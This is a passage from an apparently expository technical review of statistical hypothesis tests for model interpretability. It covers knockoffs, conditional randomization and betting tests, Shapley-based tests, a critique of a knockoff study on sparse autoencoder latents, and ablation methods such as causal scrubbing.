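When the model-X assumption holds, Knockoff+ controls the false discovery rate exactly. The CRT's guarantee covers only one feature at a time. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to its p-values has not been proven to control the false discovery rate, because the p-values can depend on each other in ways the theory doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues still found that the combination worked well in their simulations.

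Even an exact guarantee covers only the average over repetitions of the study. If every feature is null, any non-empty list is entirely false, so a false discovery rate of 0.1 means that the procedure reports findings in at most a tenth of studies. Empty lists count as having no false findings, which can lower the average. If 45% of studies gave empty lists, the other 55% could average $0.10/0.55$, or 18%, false findings without breaking the guarantee. Dependence can make the results more extreme. Li and Candès constructed a case in which their ranking procedure either finds nothing or reports a list that is entirely false. With both $q$ and $c$ at 0.1, the false list occurs in about 19% of studies.

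A feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. In the benchmark by Tansey and colleagues, their cross-validated test with a lasso found 45% of the features that truly mattered. Knockoffs with a lasso found only about 15%, while still keeping their guarantee on false discoveries. In the HIV study by Shaer and colleagues, the money reached only 6.5 for another mutation, well short of the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis, even though that mutation has a known major effect.

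Whether a feature is null also depends on which other features are in the analysis. Candès and colleagues give an example with $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$, where the response depends on $X_1 + X_2$. Any two of the three features determine the third, so each is redundant given the others, and all three are null even though together they carry all the information about the response. Adding a little independent noise to $X_3$ makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ non-null again, but detecting them may take a lot of data. Two latents that encode nearly the same concept would raise the same difficulty. In their study of Crohn's disease genetics, Candès and colleagues grouped highly correlated genetic variants into clusters and tested one representative of each, which does not identify which variant in a cluster matters.

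Leaving features out has the opposite effect. When a researcher tests 512 latents from a dictionary of 32,768, each test conditions on the other 511 but not on the rest of the dictionary. If the latent that tracks the distance between the two mentions of John is not among the 512, the latent for prompt length carries information about whether GPT-2 small answers correctly that the other 511 do not, so selecting it is not a false discovery.

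## The case for conditional tests of what a fixed model responds to

Geneticists use these methods to learn about a disease, and they can discard any model they fit along the way. Interpretability researchers already have a trained model and want to know what its output depends on. They can use the model's output where a geneticist would use the diagnosis, but this changes what the null hypothesis means, and the most obvious version of that hypothesis is almost never true.

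### Networks as tools for studying data

*DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) trains a new neural network on the features and their knockoffs together. An ordinary network controlled the false discovery rate but had very low power, and in many settings none. DeepPINK therefore adds a first layer that connects each feature only to its own knockoff, with equal starting weights, so that the two compete during training. The importance score of a feature or knockoff is its weight in this layer multiplied by the weights that lead from there to the output, and $W_j$ is the feature's squared score minus its knockoff's.

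In *DeepROCK*, Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) extended the method to pairs of features that interact. Standard interaction scores failed to control the false discovery rate, probably because two features that each matter on their own tend to get a high score as a pair even if they don't interact. Dividing the pair's score by the geometric mean of the two individual scores fixed this. *Error-controlled interaction discovery in deep neural networks* presents a later version, called Diamond.

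A feature that DeepPINK selects carries information about the dataset's label. Another network, trained earlier on the same data, may not use that feature, or may use one that DeepPINK does not select.

The same is true of some tests that start from a pretrained model. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, used TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables, both to predict the response and to generate the conditional draws. Salem notes that the null hypothesis concerns the population and doesn't depend on the predictive model used. The test found every relevant feature in eight of 11 synthetic datasets. Its false positive rate reached 10% in a dataset with two nearly identical features, which Salem attributes to imperfect conditional draws. But Salem tested that dataset's four null features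 in five runs, so 10% means two false positives in 20 tests, which could easily be chance. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) also uses a pretrained model to test for relationships in the data. In one simulation it had more power than the distilled CRT, whose distillation step had removed part of the signal.

A researcher studying one particular model needs that model's output as the response variable. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) does this for whole prompts, which is easier than attributing an output to particular features. An AI agent proposes hypotheses about a target model, for example that its recipes are longer in French than in English, and the method controls the false discovery rate among the reported behaviours.

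### Replacing part of an input

Suppose a researcher runs the CRT with the model's output $f(X)$ as the response. Most trained networks always give the same output for the same input. Once the other features are fixed, the output is therefore a function of $X_j$ alone, and it can be independent of $X_j$ only if it is constant. So the null hypothesis is true only if the model never responds to feature $j$. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) points out that changing any input to a dense neural network changes its output at least slightly, so the null hypothesis is always false. A procedure that reported every feature would then have a false discovery rate of zero, so a guarantee on that rate would be worthless.

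Burns and colleagues instead test one input $x$ at a time. They ask whether the model's output is surprising compared with its outputs when something uninformative replaces part of the input. Their Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) works as follows:

1. Run the model on $x$ and compute a statistic $t = T(f(x))$, such as the score of the predicted class.
2. Draw new values for a set of features $S$ from a replacement distribution $Q(X_S \mid X_{-S} = x_{-S})$, and leave the rest of the input alone.
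3. Run the model on the altered input and compute the statistic again.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, and calculate the p-value with the same formula as in the CRT.

The IRT reruns the model on every altered input, so the response changes along with the feature, whereas the CRT keeps the response fixed. The researcher then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values, or its stricter version if the p-values may depend on each other in arbitrary ways. With a suitable correction, the IRT provably controls the false discovery rate.

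The IRT is too expensive when each draw requires a large generative model, so Burns and colleagues also propose the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT). It draws a single replacement for each set of features, computes

$$z_i = T(f(x)) - T(f(\tilde x^{(i)})),$$

and applies the knockoff+ threshold to the $z_i$ as if they were $W$ values. The proof requires the $z_i$ to be independent. For features of one input they usually aren't, since every $z_i$ contains the same $T(f(x))$. For several independent inputs with at most $N$ tested parts each, the proven bound is $N$ times the target. With five parts and a target of 0.2 the bound is 1, which excludes nothing.

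The choice of $Q$ determines what either test can detect. Burns and colleagues want replacements that look like real data, because networks can behave strangely on inputs unlike those they trained on. But if $Q$ were the data's own conditional distribution, which the CRT uses, the real value of $X_S$ would be just one more draw from $Q$, and the real and altered outputs would be exchangeable. Over many inputs, the p-value would then fall below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, for every feature and every model. The test has power only if real inputs contain something that $Q$ tends to leave out, and Burns and colleagues say they deliberately sample from a different distribution than knockoffs do.

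Their synthetic benchmark illustrates this. Each feature is ordinary noise with probability 0.7, and otherwise comes from an "interesting" distribution centred on 4. $Q$ always draws noise. One of the models is a neural network that has learned to add up the absolute values of 25 features. It uses all of them on every input, but a feature counts as null whenever its value happens to be noise. The other model is a discontinuous rule with 100 features in pairs, which adds a weight to its output for each pair in which both values exceed 3 in absolute size. With a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the one-sided tests gave these results:

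| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Independent | Discontinuous rule | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |
| Correlated | Discontinuous rule | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

Only one rate is above the target, and only slightly. At the same false discovery rate, the two tests mostly had more power than LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring input features. The IRT's low power on the discontinuous rule may be partly due to its 100 draws per feature, which meant no p-value could be below 0.0099.

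Burns and colleagues then applied the OSFT to Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50 photographs. $Q$ was an inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible content, often background. With a target of 0.2, the test selected 72 of 222 hand-marked patches. One photograph shows two impalas, and the classifier gave "impala" a probability of 0.904. Replacing the right-hand animal lowered this to 0.307, while replacing the left-hand one lowered it only to 0.898. The OSFT selected only the right-hand impala, and LIME only the left-hand one. An advantage of the method is that readers can check the result by looking at the altered photographs. They can also see errors there. In a picture of an airship, the test selected a patch of empty sky because the inpainting was unrealistic. The selections also depended somewhat on where the patches were. When the researchers shifted automatically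 chosen patches by one pixel in each direction, the average overlap between two sets of selections was 75%.

For language, they tested 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews. The model under test was a version of BERT (an early transformer) trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, and a second version supplied replacement words. With a target of 0.15, the OSFT selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible", "disappointed" and "wonderful". These choices are sensible, but they also suggest that BERT's replacements differed systematically from the words reviewers use. If the replacements had come from the exact conditional distribution, positive and negative $z_i$ would have been about equally common and the test would have selected very few words.

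### Shapley values as conditional tests

SHAP scores features by their Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a subset $C$ of the features, let $\tilde X_C$ be an input that keeps the values of $x$ for the features in $C$ and draws the rest from their distribution given those values. (Some versions draw them from the marginal distribution instead, and researchers disagree about which is right.) The average effect of also keeping feature $j$ is

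$$\gamma_{j,C} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) - f(\tilde X_C)\big],$$

and the Shapley value $\phi_j$ is a weighted average of $\gamma_{j,C}$ over all subsets $C$ that leave out $j$, with the same total weight on each size of subset.

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, showed that each term has a matching hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is

$$f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_C),$$

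which means that keeping the real value of feature $j$ makes no difference to the distribution of the model's output. The test compares an output with feature $j$ kept against $K$ outputs with it redrawn, and calculates a p-value in the usual way.

The model and the input are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the features that the researcher redraws. The p-value shows where the output with the real value falls among the outputs without it, and does not reflect chance in data collection. If $C$ contains every feature except $j$, no features remain to redraw once $j$ is also kept. The left-hand side is then the single number $f(x)$, and the test becomes the IRT.

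This gives the researcher unusual control over statistical significance. Teneggi and colleagues consider a version that averages $L$ outputs on each side of the comparison. As $L$ grows, the p-value approaches its minimum of $1/(K+1)$ whenever $\gamma_{j,C}$ is positive, however small. Someone testing a model can thus make a tiny effect significant by running a computer for longer, which a geneticist with a fixed number of patients can't do. Researchers therefore need to report the effect's size alongside its p-value.

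With a single output on each side, the size of a Shapley term does limit the expected p-value. Suppose that $f$ is a probability. The difference between two outputs is then at most 1, so its mean $\gamma_{j,C}$ cannot exceed the probability that the difference is positive. An output with the feature redrawn therefore matches or beats the output with the feature kept at most a fraction $1 - \gamma_{j,C}$ of the time, which gives

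$$\mathbb{E}[p] \le 1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma_{j,C}.$$

For large $K$, this bound guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only if $\gamma_{j,C}$ exceeds 0.95. The bound is loose because a p-value measures how consistently the output rises, while a Shapley term measures the average rise. If keeping feature $j$ always raised the output from 0.50 to 0.60, the p-value would be as small as possible, but the bound would be about 0.9.

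Teneggi and colleagues illustrated the consequences with a classifier that detects malaria-infected cells in images of blood. They divided each image into quadrants and ran eight tests per quadrant, one for each subset $C$ of the other three. They hid quadrants using average values from the training images, not conditional draws. When only one quadrant contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight of its tests rejected the null hypothesis. When two quadrants contained infected cells, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of them, only the four tests that hid the other infected quadrant rejected the null hypothesis. With that quadrant visible, the second infected cell added nothing. A score of 0.5 does not show this pattern, and it is too low for their bound to establish that the quadrant matters at all.

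### Concepts in an embedding

A radiologist may care more about whether a model responds to the size of a nodule than about which pixels it responds to. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed tests for concepts of this kind. The models they study have an encoder that turns an image into an embedding $H$, a vector of several hundred numbers, and a classifier $g$ that turns the embedding into a score $\hat Y = g(H)$ for some class. In vision-language models such as CLIP, a text encoder produces vectors in the same space, so encoding the word "stripes" gives a direction $c_j$ for stripes. The amount of the concept in an image is the inner product $Z_j = \langle c_j, H\rangle$. Because these features are computed from an activation vector, the tests come closer than the earlier work to testing a model's internal parts.

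Teneggi and Sulam define three null hypotheses. Their example is the class "dog" and the concept "stick", which often appears in pictures of dogs.

| Importance | Null hypothesis | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $\hat Y \perp Z_j$ | Across images, the "dog" score is unrelated to the amount of "stick" |
| Global conditional | $\hat Y \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$ | "Stick" gives no further information about the score once "tail", "paws" and the other concepts are known |
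| Local conditional | $\hat Y_{S \cup \{j\}} \overset{d}{=} \hat Y_S$ | For one image, also fixing its amount of "stick" doesn't change the distribution of scores among embeddings that match it on the concepts in $S$ |

In the last row, $\hat Y_S$ is the classifier's score on a random embedding that has the image's values for the concepts in $S$. The second hypothesis avoids the difficulty that Burns and colleagues identified. Twenty concept scores don't determine an embedding of several hundred numbers, so the output can still vary when all twenty scores are fixed. The hypothesis can therefore be true even if the model is deterministic.

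When the classifier is linear, with $\hat Y = \langle w, H\rangle$, checking whether $w$ is orthogonal to $c_j$ can't replace a test of independence. Teneggi and Sulam prove that in three or more dimensions neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other. Suppose the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the concept score is the first coordinate and the output is the second. The two directions are orthogonal, but the concept score and the output are dependent. If the first coordinate is 0.9, for example, the second must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. The output can also be independent of the concept score when the directions aren't orthogonal. Suppose the concept score is still $H_1$, but $H_2 = -H_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of $H_1$, and the output is $H_1 + H_2$. The classifier gives $H_1$ a weight of 1, yet its output is $\varepsilon$,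 which is independent of $H_1$. Changing $H_1$ alone would still change the output. Independence depends on how the coordinates of the embeddings vary together, which can't be determined from the weights.

### Betting on concepts

Teneggi and Sulam test all three hypotheses by betting, with a procedure called SKIT for the first and two new ones, c-SKIT and x-SKIT, for the others. In c-SKIT, the researcher takes a new image at each round, records $u_t = (\hat Y, Z_j, Z_{-j})$, and makes a copy $\tilde u_t$ in which a conditional draw replaces $Z_j$. The bet relies on a function learned from earlier rounds,

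$$\rho_t(u) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s<t}\big[k(u, u_s) - k(u, \tilde u_s)\big],$$

where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two records are. The function is positive where real records have been more common than synthetic ones. The money changes as in the betting test by Shaer and colleagues, but the score for each round is

$$\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(u_t) - \rho_t(\tilde u_t)\big)$$

instead of +1, −1 or 0. The classifier never has to run on an altered embedding, because c-SKIT needs only recorded scores.

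In x-SKIT, each round instead draws two embeddings for the image under study, one that matches it on $S$ and $j$ and one that matches it only on $S$. The classifier runs on both, and the researcher bets on the difference between the two outputs. As in SHAP-XRT, the researcher can generate as many rounds as computing resources allow. Betting makes this less of a problem, because a stronger effect usually takes fewer rounds to detect. Teneggi and Sulam therefore rank concepts by how quickly each concept's test rejects. This ranking worked in their experiments, though they have no guarantee on the rejection times.

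When several concepts are tested together, a procedure based on e-values controls the false discovery rate. With 20 concepts and a target rate of 0.05, the first finding requires an e-value of 400, the second 200, the third about 133, and so on. If no concept reaches 400, the procedure reports nothing.

Both new tests need conditional distributions, and Teneggi and Sulam estimate these from stored images without training a generative model. To redraw $Z_j$ for an image, they weight every stored image by how closely its other concept scores match the original's, pick one at random according to the weights, and take its value of $Z_j$ plus a little noise. For x-SKIT, they redraw all the concepts outside the fixed set, then use the embedding of the stored image whose concept scores are nearest to the result, so the classifier always runs on the embedding of a real image.

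### Results on synthetic and real images

With three synthetic variables and exact conditional distributions, all three tests kept false positives within the 5% level over 100 repetitions, and they rejected the null hypothesis sooner when the effect was stronger. A linear kernel did not detect the conditional effect at any strength, but a more flexible kernel did.

The next experiment used a network trained to count coloured handwritten digits in an image, with over 99% accuracy. The response was the predicted number of red threes, and the features were the predicted numbers of other digits. Teneggi and Sulam had generated the images so that red threes were more common when the product of the numbers of orange threes and green fives was large, and were unrelated to blue twos and purple sevens. The tests recovered this structure, although with only 100 images c-SKIT wrongly ranked blue twos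 above green fives. On single images, x-SKIT correctly found green fives important only when orange threes were present.

These results show that the tests work as statistical procedures, but not that the network looks at green fives. A network that found the red threes and ignored all other digits would give the same results, since the digits are related in the images themselves. Teneggi and Sulam also ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image that influence an output. It highlighted only the red threes. They consider this potentially misleading because users wouldn't learn that the prediction depends on green fives. But Grad-CAM may well have been right about what the network used for counting.

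The experiments on photographs used eight vision-language models. For AwA2, a dataset of animal pictures, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 attributes for each of ten species, ten that the species has and ten that it lacks. They compared their rankings with those of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which trains a new linear model to predict the label from the concept scores. The PCBM classified 95.1% of the images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the original classifiers, so its rankings explain a different, less accurate model. Of the ten attributes that each method ranked highest, the species had 65% with SKIT, 57% with c-SKIT and 53% with the PCBM. Picking ten at random would give 50%, so c-SKIT did only slightly better than chance. This measure is rough, though, because a classifier may reasonably respond to the absence of stripes when it scores a picture for "lion".

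On CUB, a dataset of bird images, x-SKIT did much better. The test covered 14 attributes on each of 100 images, seven present and seven absent, using human annotations in place of concept scores. Results were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of selected attributes that are present with the share of present attributes that are selected. The score was 0.93 with one other attribute fixed and 0.88 with four fixed, because each additional attribute adds less when more are already known. Selecting all 14 attributes would score 0.67. The task was made easier by using the attributes most distinctive of the species as the present ones. Images that share a distinctive attribute are more likely to show the same species, so the classifier's score tends to be higher on them whatever visual cues it uses.

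Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, has no concept annotations, so Teneggi and Sulam could only check whether the eight models produced similar rankings. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement was 0.51 for SKIT, 0.54 for c-SKIT and 0.45 for the PCBM. The single-image tests also identified concepts that may not matter for the class as a whole, such as "fishing" for a picture of an English springer spaniel in water.

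Some of the c-SKIT findings on Imagenette may come from imprecise conditional draws. Teneggi and Sulam set the weights so that each draw effectively came from 2,000 stored images, about a fifth of the 9,469 in the training set. That is roughly two classes' worth of images, so each draw conditioned only loosely on the 19 other concepts. If the draws don't fully preserve a concept's relations to the others, c-SKIT can reject a true null hypothesis for the same reason that a shuffling test does. Agreement between models wouldn't reveal such errors, because all eight models processed the same images and would tend to make the same errors.

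## Knockoffs applied to sparse autoencoder latents

Teneggi and Sulam tested about 20 concepts at a time, all named in advance. A sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of unnamed latents, so testing them can produce many more false discoveries. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar used the knockoff filter to find latents related to the sentiment of film reviews. The study is small, but it seems to be the only one that uses knockoffs on latents as its main method.

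### The experiment

The activations came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, and the sparse autoencoder had 32,768 latents. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. Estimating how all 32,768 latents vary together would have taken far more sentences.

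Enkhbayar built the knockoffs with the explicit construction for normal distributions, using the same value of $s$ for every latent, and added 0.002 to each diagonal entry of the estimated covariance matrix to keep the calculation stable. A logistic regression with a lasso-type penalty then predicted the label from all 1,024 columns, and its coefficients gave the $W$ values.

With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, knockoff+ selected 129 latents, at a threshold of 0.158. These figures reveal how many latents had strongly negative values. The condition

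$$\frac{1 + N^-(0.158)}{129} \le 0.1$$

allows at most 11 latents with $W_j \le -0.158$. Barring ties, there were exactly 11, because knockoff+ takes the smallest threshold that works, and with 10 it could have gone lower.

Enkhbayar argues for knockoffs on the grounds that interpretability researchers search through thousands of latents and then report those that correlate with a task or look meaningful. Interventions give better evidence about a single latent, but testing 512 latents without a correction produces many false positives. Knockoffs test all the latents together and account for the correlations between them. The criticism of current practice is fair, and statisticians share it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple testing for circuits among the problems statisticians could work on.

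The other evidence that the 129 latents are real is weaker than it looks. Enkhbayar reports a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79 between selected and unselected latents, which is the difference between their average $W$ values divided by a typical standard deviation. But the filter chose latents for their high $W$ values, so a gap was inevitable. Comparing the top quarter of draws from a normal distribution with the rest gives about 2.7 by the same formula, even with no signal.

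The regression also classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, but these were the sentences it was fitted to. Enkhbayar attributes this figure to the selected latents in one place and to the fit on all 1,024 columns in another. This matters a lot because ordinary least squares fitted to 4,096 random labels would get roughly 72% of them right with 1,024 columns and about 57% with 129. The penalty would lower both numbers by an amount that is hard to guess.

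### Sentiment labels and the model's own behaviour

The response variable in this experiment is the dataset's label. Pythia-70M supplied the activations but wasn't used to classify the reviews, so a selected latent may carry information about sentiment that the model doesn't use. Enkhbayar partly concedes this, writing that association with the task doesn't necessarily imply causal importance, but also describes the selected latents as genuine computational patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes the same distinction between a useful predictor and a variable that the model uses.

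*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) estimates how often association coincides with causal effect, using two larger Pythia models and a simpler test of association. The experiment matched each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and took the 150 strongest matches at each of four layers. It then removed each latent's contribution on fresh text and measured whether the model got worse at predicting that token in particular. This happened for 45% of the latents that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. Association was therefore a useful guide, but it was wrong or unconfirmed more than half of the time. The share ranged from 24% at layer 4 of the smaller model to 58% at layer 16 of the larger one. Some of the failures may be real effects too small to detect.

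In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) cite Enkhbayar's study and object that controlling selection errors doesn't test the effect of an intervention. They prove that scores computed from recorded activations and outputs generally can't determine that effect. An intervention can push the activation in a direction in which the recorded activations never varied, and the recorded data then can't show how the model responds to that change.

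They also measured the problem in four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders. Instead of knockoffs, they mainly used a similar method that computes an importance score allowing for dependence between latents, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The response variable was the model's log-probability for the correct answer, which should tie the scores more closely to the model's behaviour than sentiment labels would. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of each selected latent's direction to the activation. The latent with the highest importance score had the largest steering effect in only three of 28 combinations of model and task. An estimate based on the model's gradients identified the latent with the largest effect in 16.

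Guo and colleagues afterwards chose one example as an illustration, in which Gemma-2-9B received the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zero-ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Normal copies of sparse latents

Even as a study of sentiment labels, the experiment has a problem with its knockoffs. Latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest $W$, was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A knockoff drawn from a normal distribution is often negative and almost never exactly zero, so the original column can be told from the copy by looking for zeros. Swapping the two would therefore change the joint distribution, which violates an assumption of the proof of false discovery control. Enkhbayar writes that the guarantee needs no assumption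 of normality, which is true of knockoffs in general but not of copies drawn from a normal distribution.

The mismatch matters because it can favour the originals over their copies. Suppose latent A measures how strongly a review praises the acting, and latent B is active only when A exceeds 1, with a value equal to the excess plus a little noise. Suppose the chance of a positive label depends only on A, and starts to rise only when A passes 1. Latent B is then null, since it adds no information about the label once A is known. But the regression is linear, and a straight line in A fits the label badly. B's relationship with A bends at 1, where the chance of a positive label also starts to rise, so the regression gives B a large coefficient. A proper knockoff of B would have the same bent relationship with A and would predict the label just as well. The normal copy reproduces B's correlation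 with A but only a weakened version of the bend, so $W$ for latent B will usually be positive.

It's hard to know how common such cases are among the 512 latents. *When knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) names non-normal data and poor covariance estimates as the two main dangers with normal knockoffs. It finds that violations of exchangeability occur in common settings, especially when the variables depend strongly on one another. The paper detects these violations by training a classifier to distinguish real data from knockoffs, which should be easy for latents with many zeros.

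Enkhbayar also doesn't report the value of $s$, which could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.95 under the settings used. Because the covariance matrix wasn't rescaled, a latent with variance $v$ has a correlation of $1 - s/v$ with its own knockoff. For a latent with variance 1, that correlation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.996, and near the upper end the test would have very little power.

### Excluded and unselected latents

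Like the prompt-length latent in the earlier example, a selected latent may be a proxy for one of the 32,256 latents excluded from the analysis. This is more likely when the excluded latent is rare but specific, because latents were chosen by average activation. A latent that fires only on the word "dreadful" would have a low average and could easily be excluded, leaving a more general latent to carry its information. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the rule may miss rare latents, but not that it changes the meaning of the null hypothesis for the rest.

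A better rule might keep each latent together with the ones it depends on most. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* suggests this could be feasible. It estimated which latents in the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders remain related once the others are known. The resulting network was sparse and stable under resampling, and it contained many small neighbourhoods of latents with related meanings. Neither raw correlations nor the similarity of the latents' directions explained the network well, so a screen based on those would probably miss many neighbours.

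Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry task-relevant signal and 75% don't. The 75% claim doesn't follow, because the filter doesn't limit how many relevant latents it misses. Of the 383 unselected latents, 203 had positive reported $W$ values and at most 169 had negative values above −0.158. If all of these latents were null and the knockoffs were valid, the two groups should be about equal in size. The excess of 34 or more is a little under two standard deviations, which is only weak evidence that some of the unselected latents matter.

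The proportion of latents selected also depends on the number of sentences. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) applied knockoffs to the concepts that image models learn, two years before Enkhbayar described the sentiment study as the first application to interpretability. With real labels, their filter selected more than 80% of the concepts, even when the concepts came from an autoencoder trained without the labels. On images of coloured digits, where the task was to name the digit, it selected latents for colour and brightness. Xu and colleagues explain that nearly every learned concept depends at least slightly on the label. If the same is true of Pythia's latents, using more sentences would raise the proportion selected well above 25%.

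Enkhbayar says that latents with strongly negative $W$ values encode misleading patterns that a simple correlation test would have selected. The lowest value was −0.445, for latent 12340. But null features get negative values half of the time, as *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) points out, so a few hundred null latents will produce some fairly large negative values by chance. The filter's estimate of false findings assumes that the 11 latents below −0.158 are chance results of this kind.

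### Checks that would test the result

The most useful missing check is probably an experiment with planted labels. A researcher would keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from, say, 50 of the 512 latents, and count how many of the other 462 the filter selects. Xu and colleagues did this with concepts learned from photographs of faces. Averaged over ten trials, the false discovery rate stayed below the target of 0.1, while a lasso-type regression without knockoffs usually exceeded it. But their labels came from a linear formula, which is the easiest case for normal knockoffs. Testing for the problem with latents A and B would require labels generated by a formula with a bend or a step.

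An easier check is to shuffle the real labels, which makes every latent null. Knockoff+ should then select something in at most 10% of repetitions. A higher rate would show that the procedure is broken, but a pass would be only weak evidence that it works, because shuffling leaves no important latents and so can't test whether the procedure wrongly selects null latents that are correlated with important ones.

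Enkhbayar drew one set of knockoffs, with one random seed. Repeating the draw would show whether the procedure selects the same latents each time. It might not, since results varied considerably between runs in the breast cancer study by Liu and colleagues. A stable list would not prove that the knockoffs are valid, because every draw would share the same mismatch with the real latents.

Testing on held-out sentences would show how much of the 77.4% accuracy is due to overfitting and whether the 129 selected latents predict sentiment about as well as all 512. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* also recommends comparing such classifiers with one trained directly on the original activations, to see whether the sparse autoencoder helps.

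The remaining checks test the knockoffs themselves and don't need labels. Reporting each latent's correlation with its knockoff copy would show whether the test could realistically tell the two apart. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes several measures of how well knockoffs satisfy the swapping condition. One, based on nearest neighbours, has an expected value of 1/2 if swapping leaves the distribution unchanged and a higher expected value if it doesn't.

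### Ablation with a correction for multiple testing

Nobody seems to have repeated the sentiment study. The closest work to a replication is Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, which compared knockoffs with ablation on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For each of 89 candidate latents, Khera ran the model with and without the latent and accumulated the evidence as an e-value, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values with a target of 0.05. The procedure selected six latents, so each had an e-value of at least $89/(0.05 \times 6)$, or about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs drawn from a normal distribution selected no latents.

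This result is weak evidence that ablation is the better method, because knockoffs had little chance of selecting anything. At a target of 0.05, knockoff+ has to select at least 20 latents or none. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) describes the method as nearly powerless when the number of detectable features is below this minimum. If only about six of the 89 latents matter, even perfect knockoffs would almost always have selected none. A target of 0.2 would have lowered the minimum to five and made the comparison fairer. The two methods also test different null hypotheses, so they needn't agree even with unlimited data.

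The result answers part of Enkhbayar's argument. Intervention studies often don't correct for multiple testing, but they can do so without knockoffs or any model of how the latents vary together. Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs on a synthetic task with known answers.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also corrected its ablation results for multiple testing, using the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It compared latents tied to a single token with random latents of matched size, and found a significant difference in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B with one family of sparse autoencoders and in 24 of 25 with another. Each test compares groups of latents, between 51 and 322 per layer where counts are reported, so a significant result does not identify which latents in that layer matter.

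## The case for ablation with resampled or optimised values

A geneticist can't rerun a patient's life with one gene changed, but researchers can do something very close to that with a trained model. They run a prompt, change one component, and run the prompt again with everything upstream unchanged, so any difference in the output is an effect of the change. No hidden variable can produce the difference, and the researchers don't need to estimate how the components vary together.

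Recorded activations can't settle whether a network uses a feature. In Teneggi and Sulam's digit-counting experiment, for example, they left it unclear whether the network used green fives to predict the number of red threes. Replacing the green fives in an image and checking whether the prediction changes would answer this directly.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the same kind of test inside a model. The researcher stores a component's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is important for recalling where the landmark is.

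### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a circuit lists the important components and assigns each one a meaning. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offers a practical test of such an explanation as a whole.

The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and maps each node to a component of the model. In Redwood Research's example, the input is a list of three numbers. According to the explanation, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is above 3, and D combines them into "at least one is above 3". Component C and the third number don't matter.

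The algorithm picks a random reference input and works backwards from the output:

1. Look at each component that feeds into the current one.
2. If the explanation gives that component a meaning, pick a random input from the dataset that agrees with the reference input on that meaning. Compute the component by going through these steps again, with the new input as the reference.
3. If the explanation gives it no meaning, use its activation on a completely random input. All such components that feed into the same place share one random input.
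4. Compute the current component from the values collected.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). Component A can then take its first number from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B takes its second number from some other input, and C's activation can come from any input. The model then computes one answer from pieces of many inputs, as many as 51 in one of Redwood Research's experiments. If the explanation is right, these swaps should not change the average loss.

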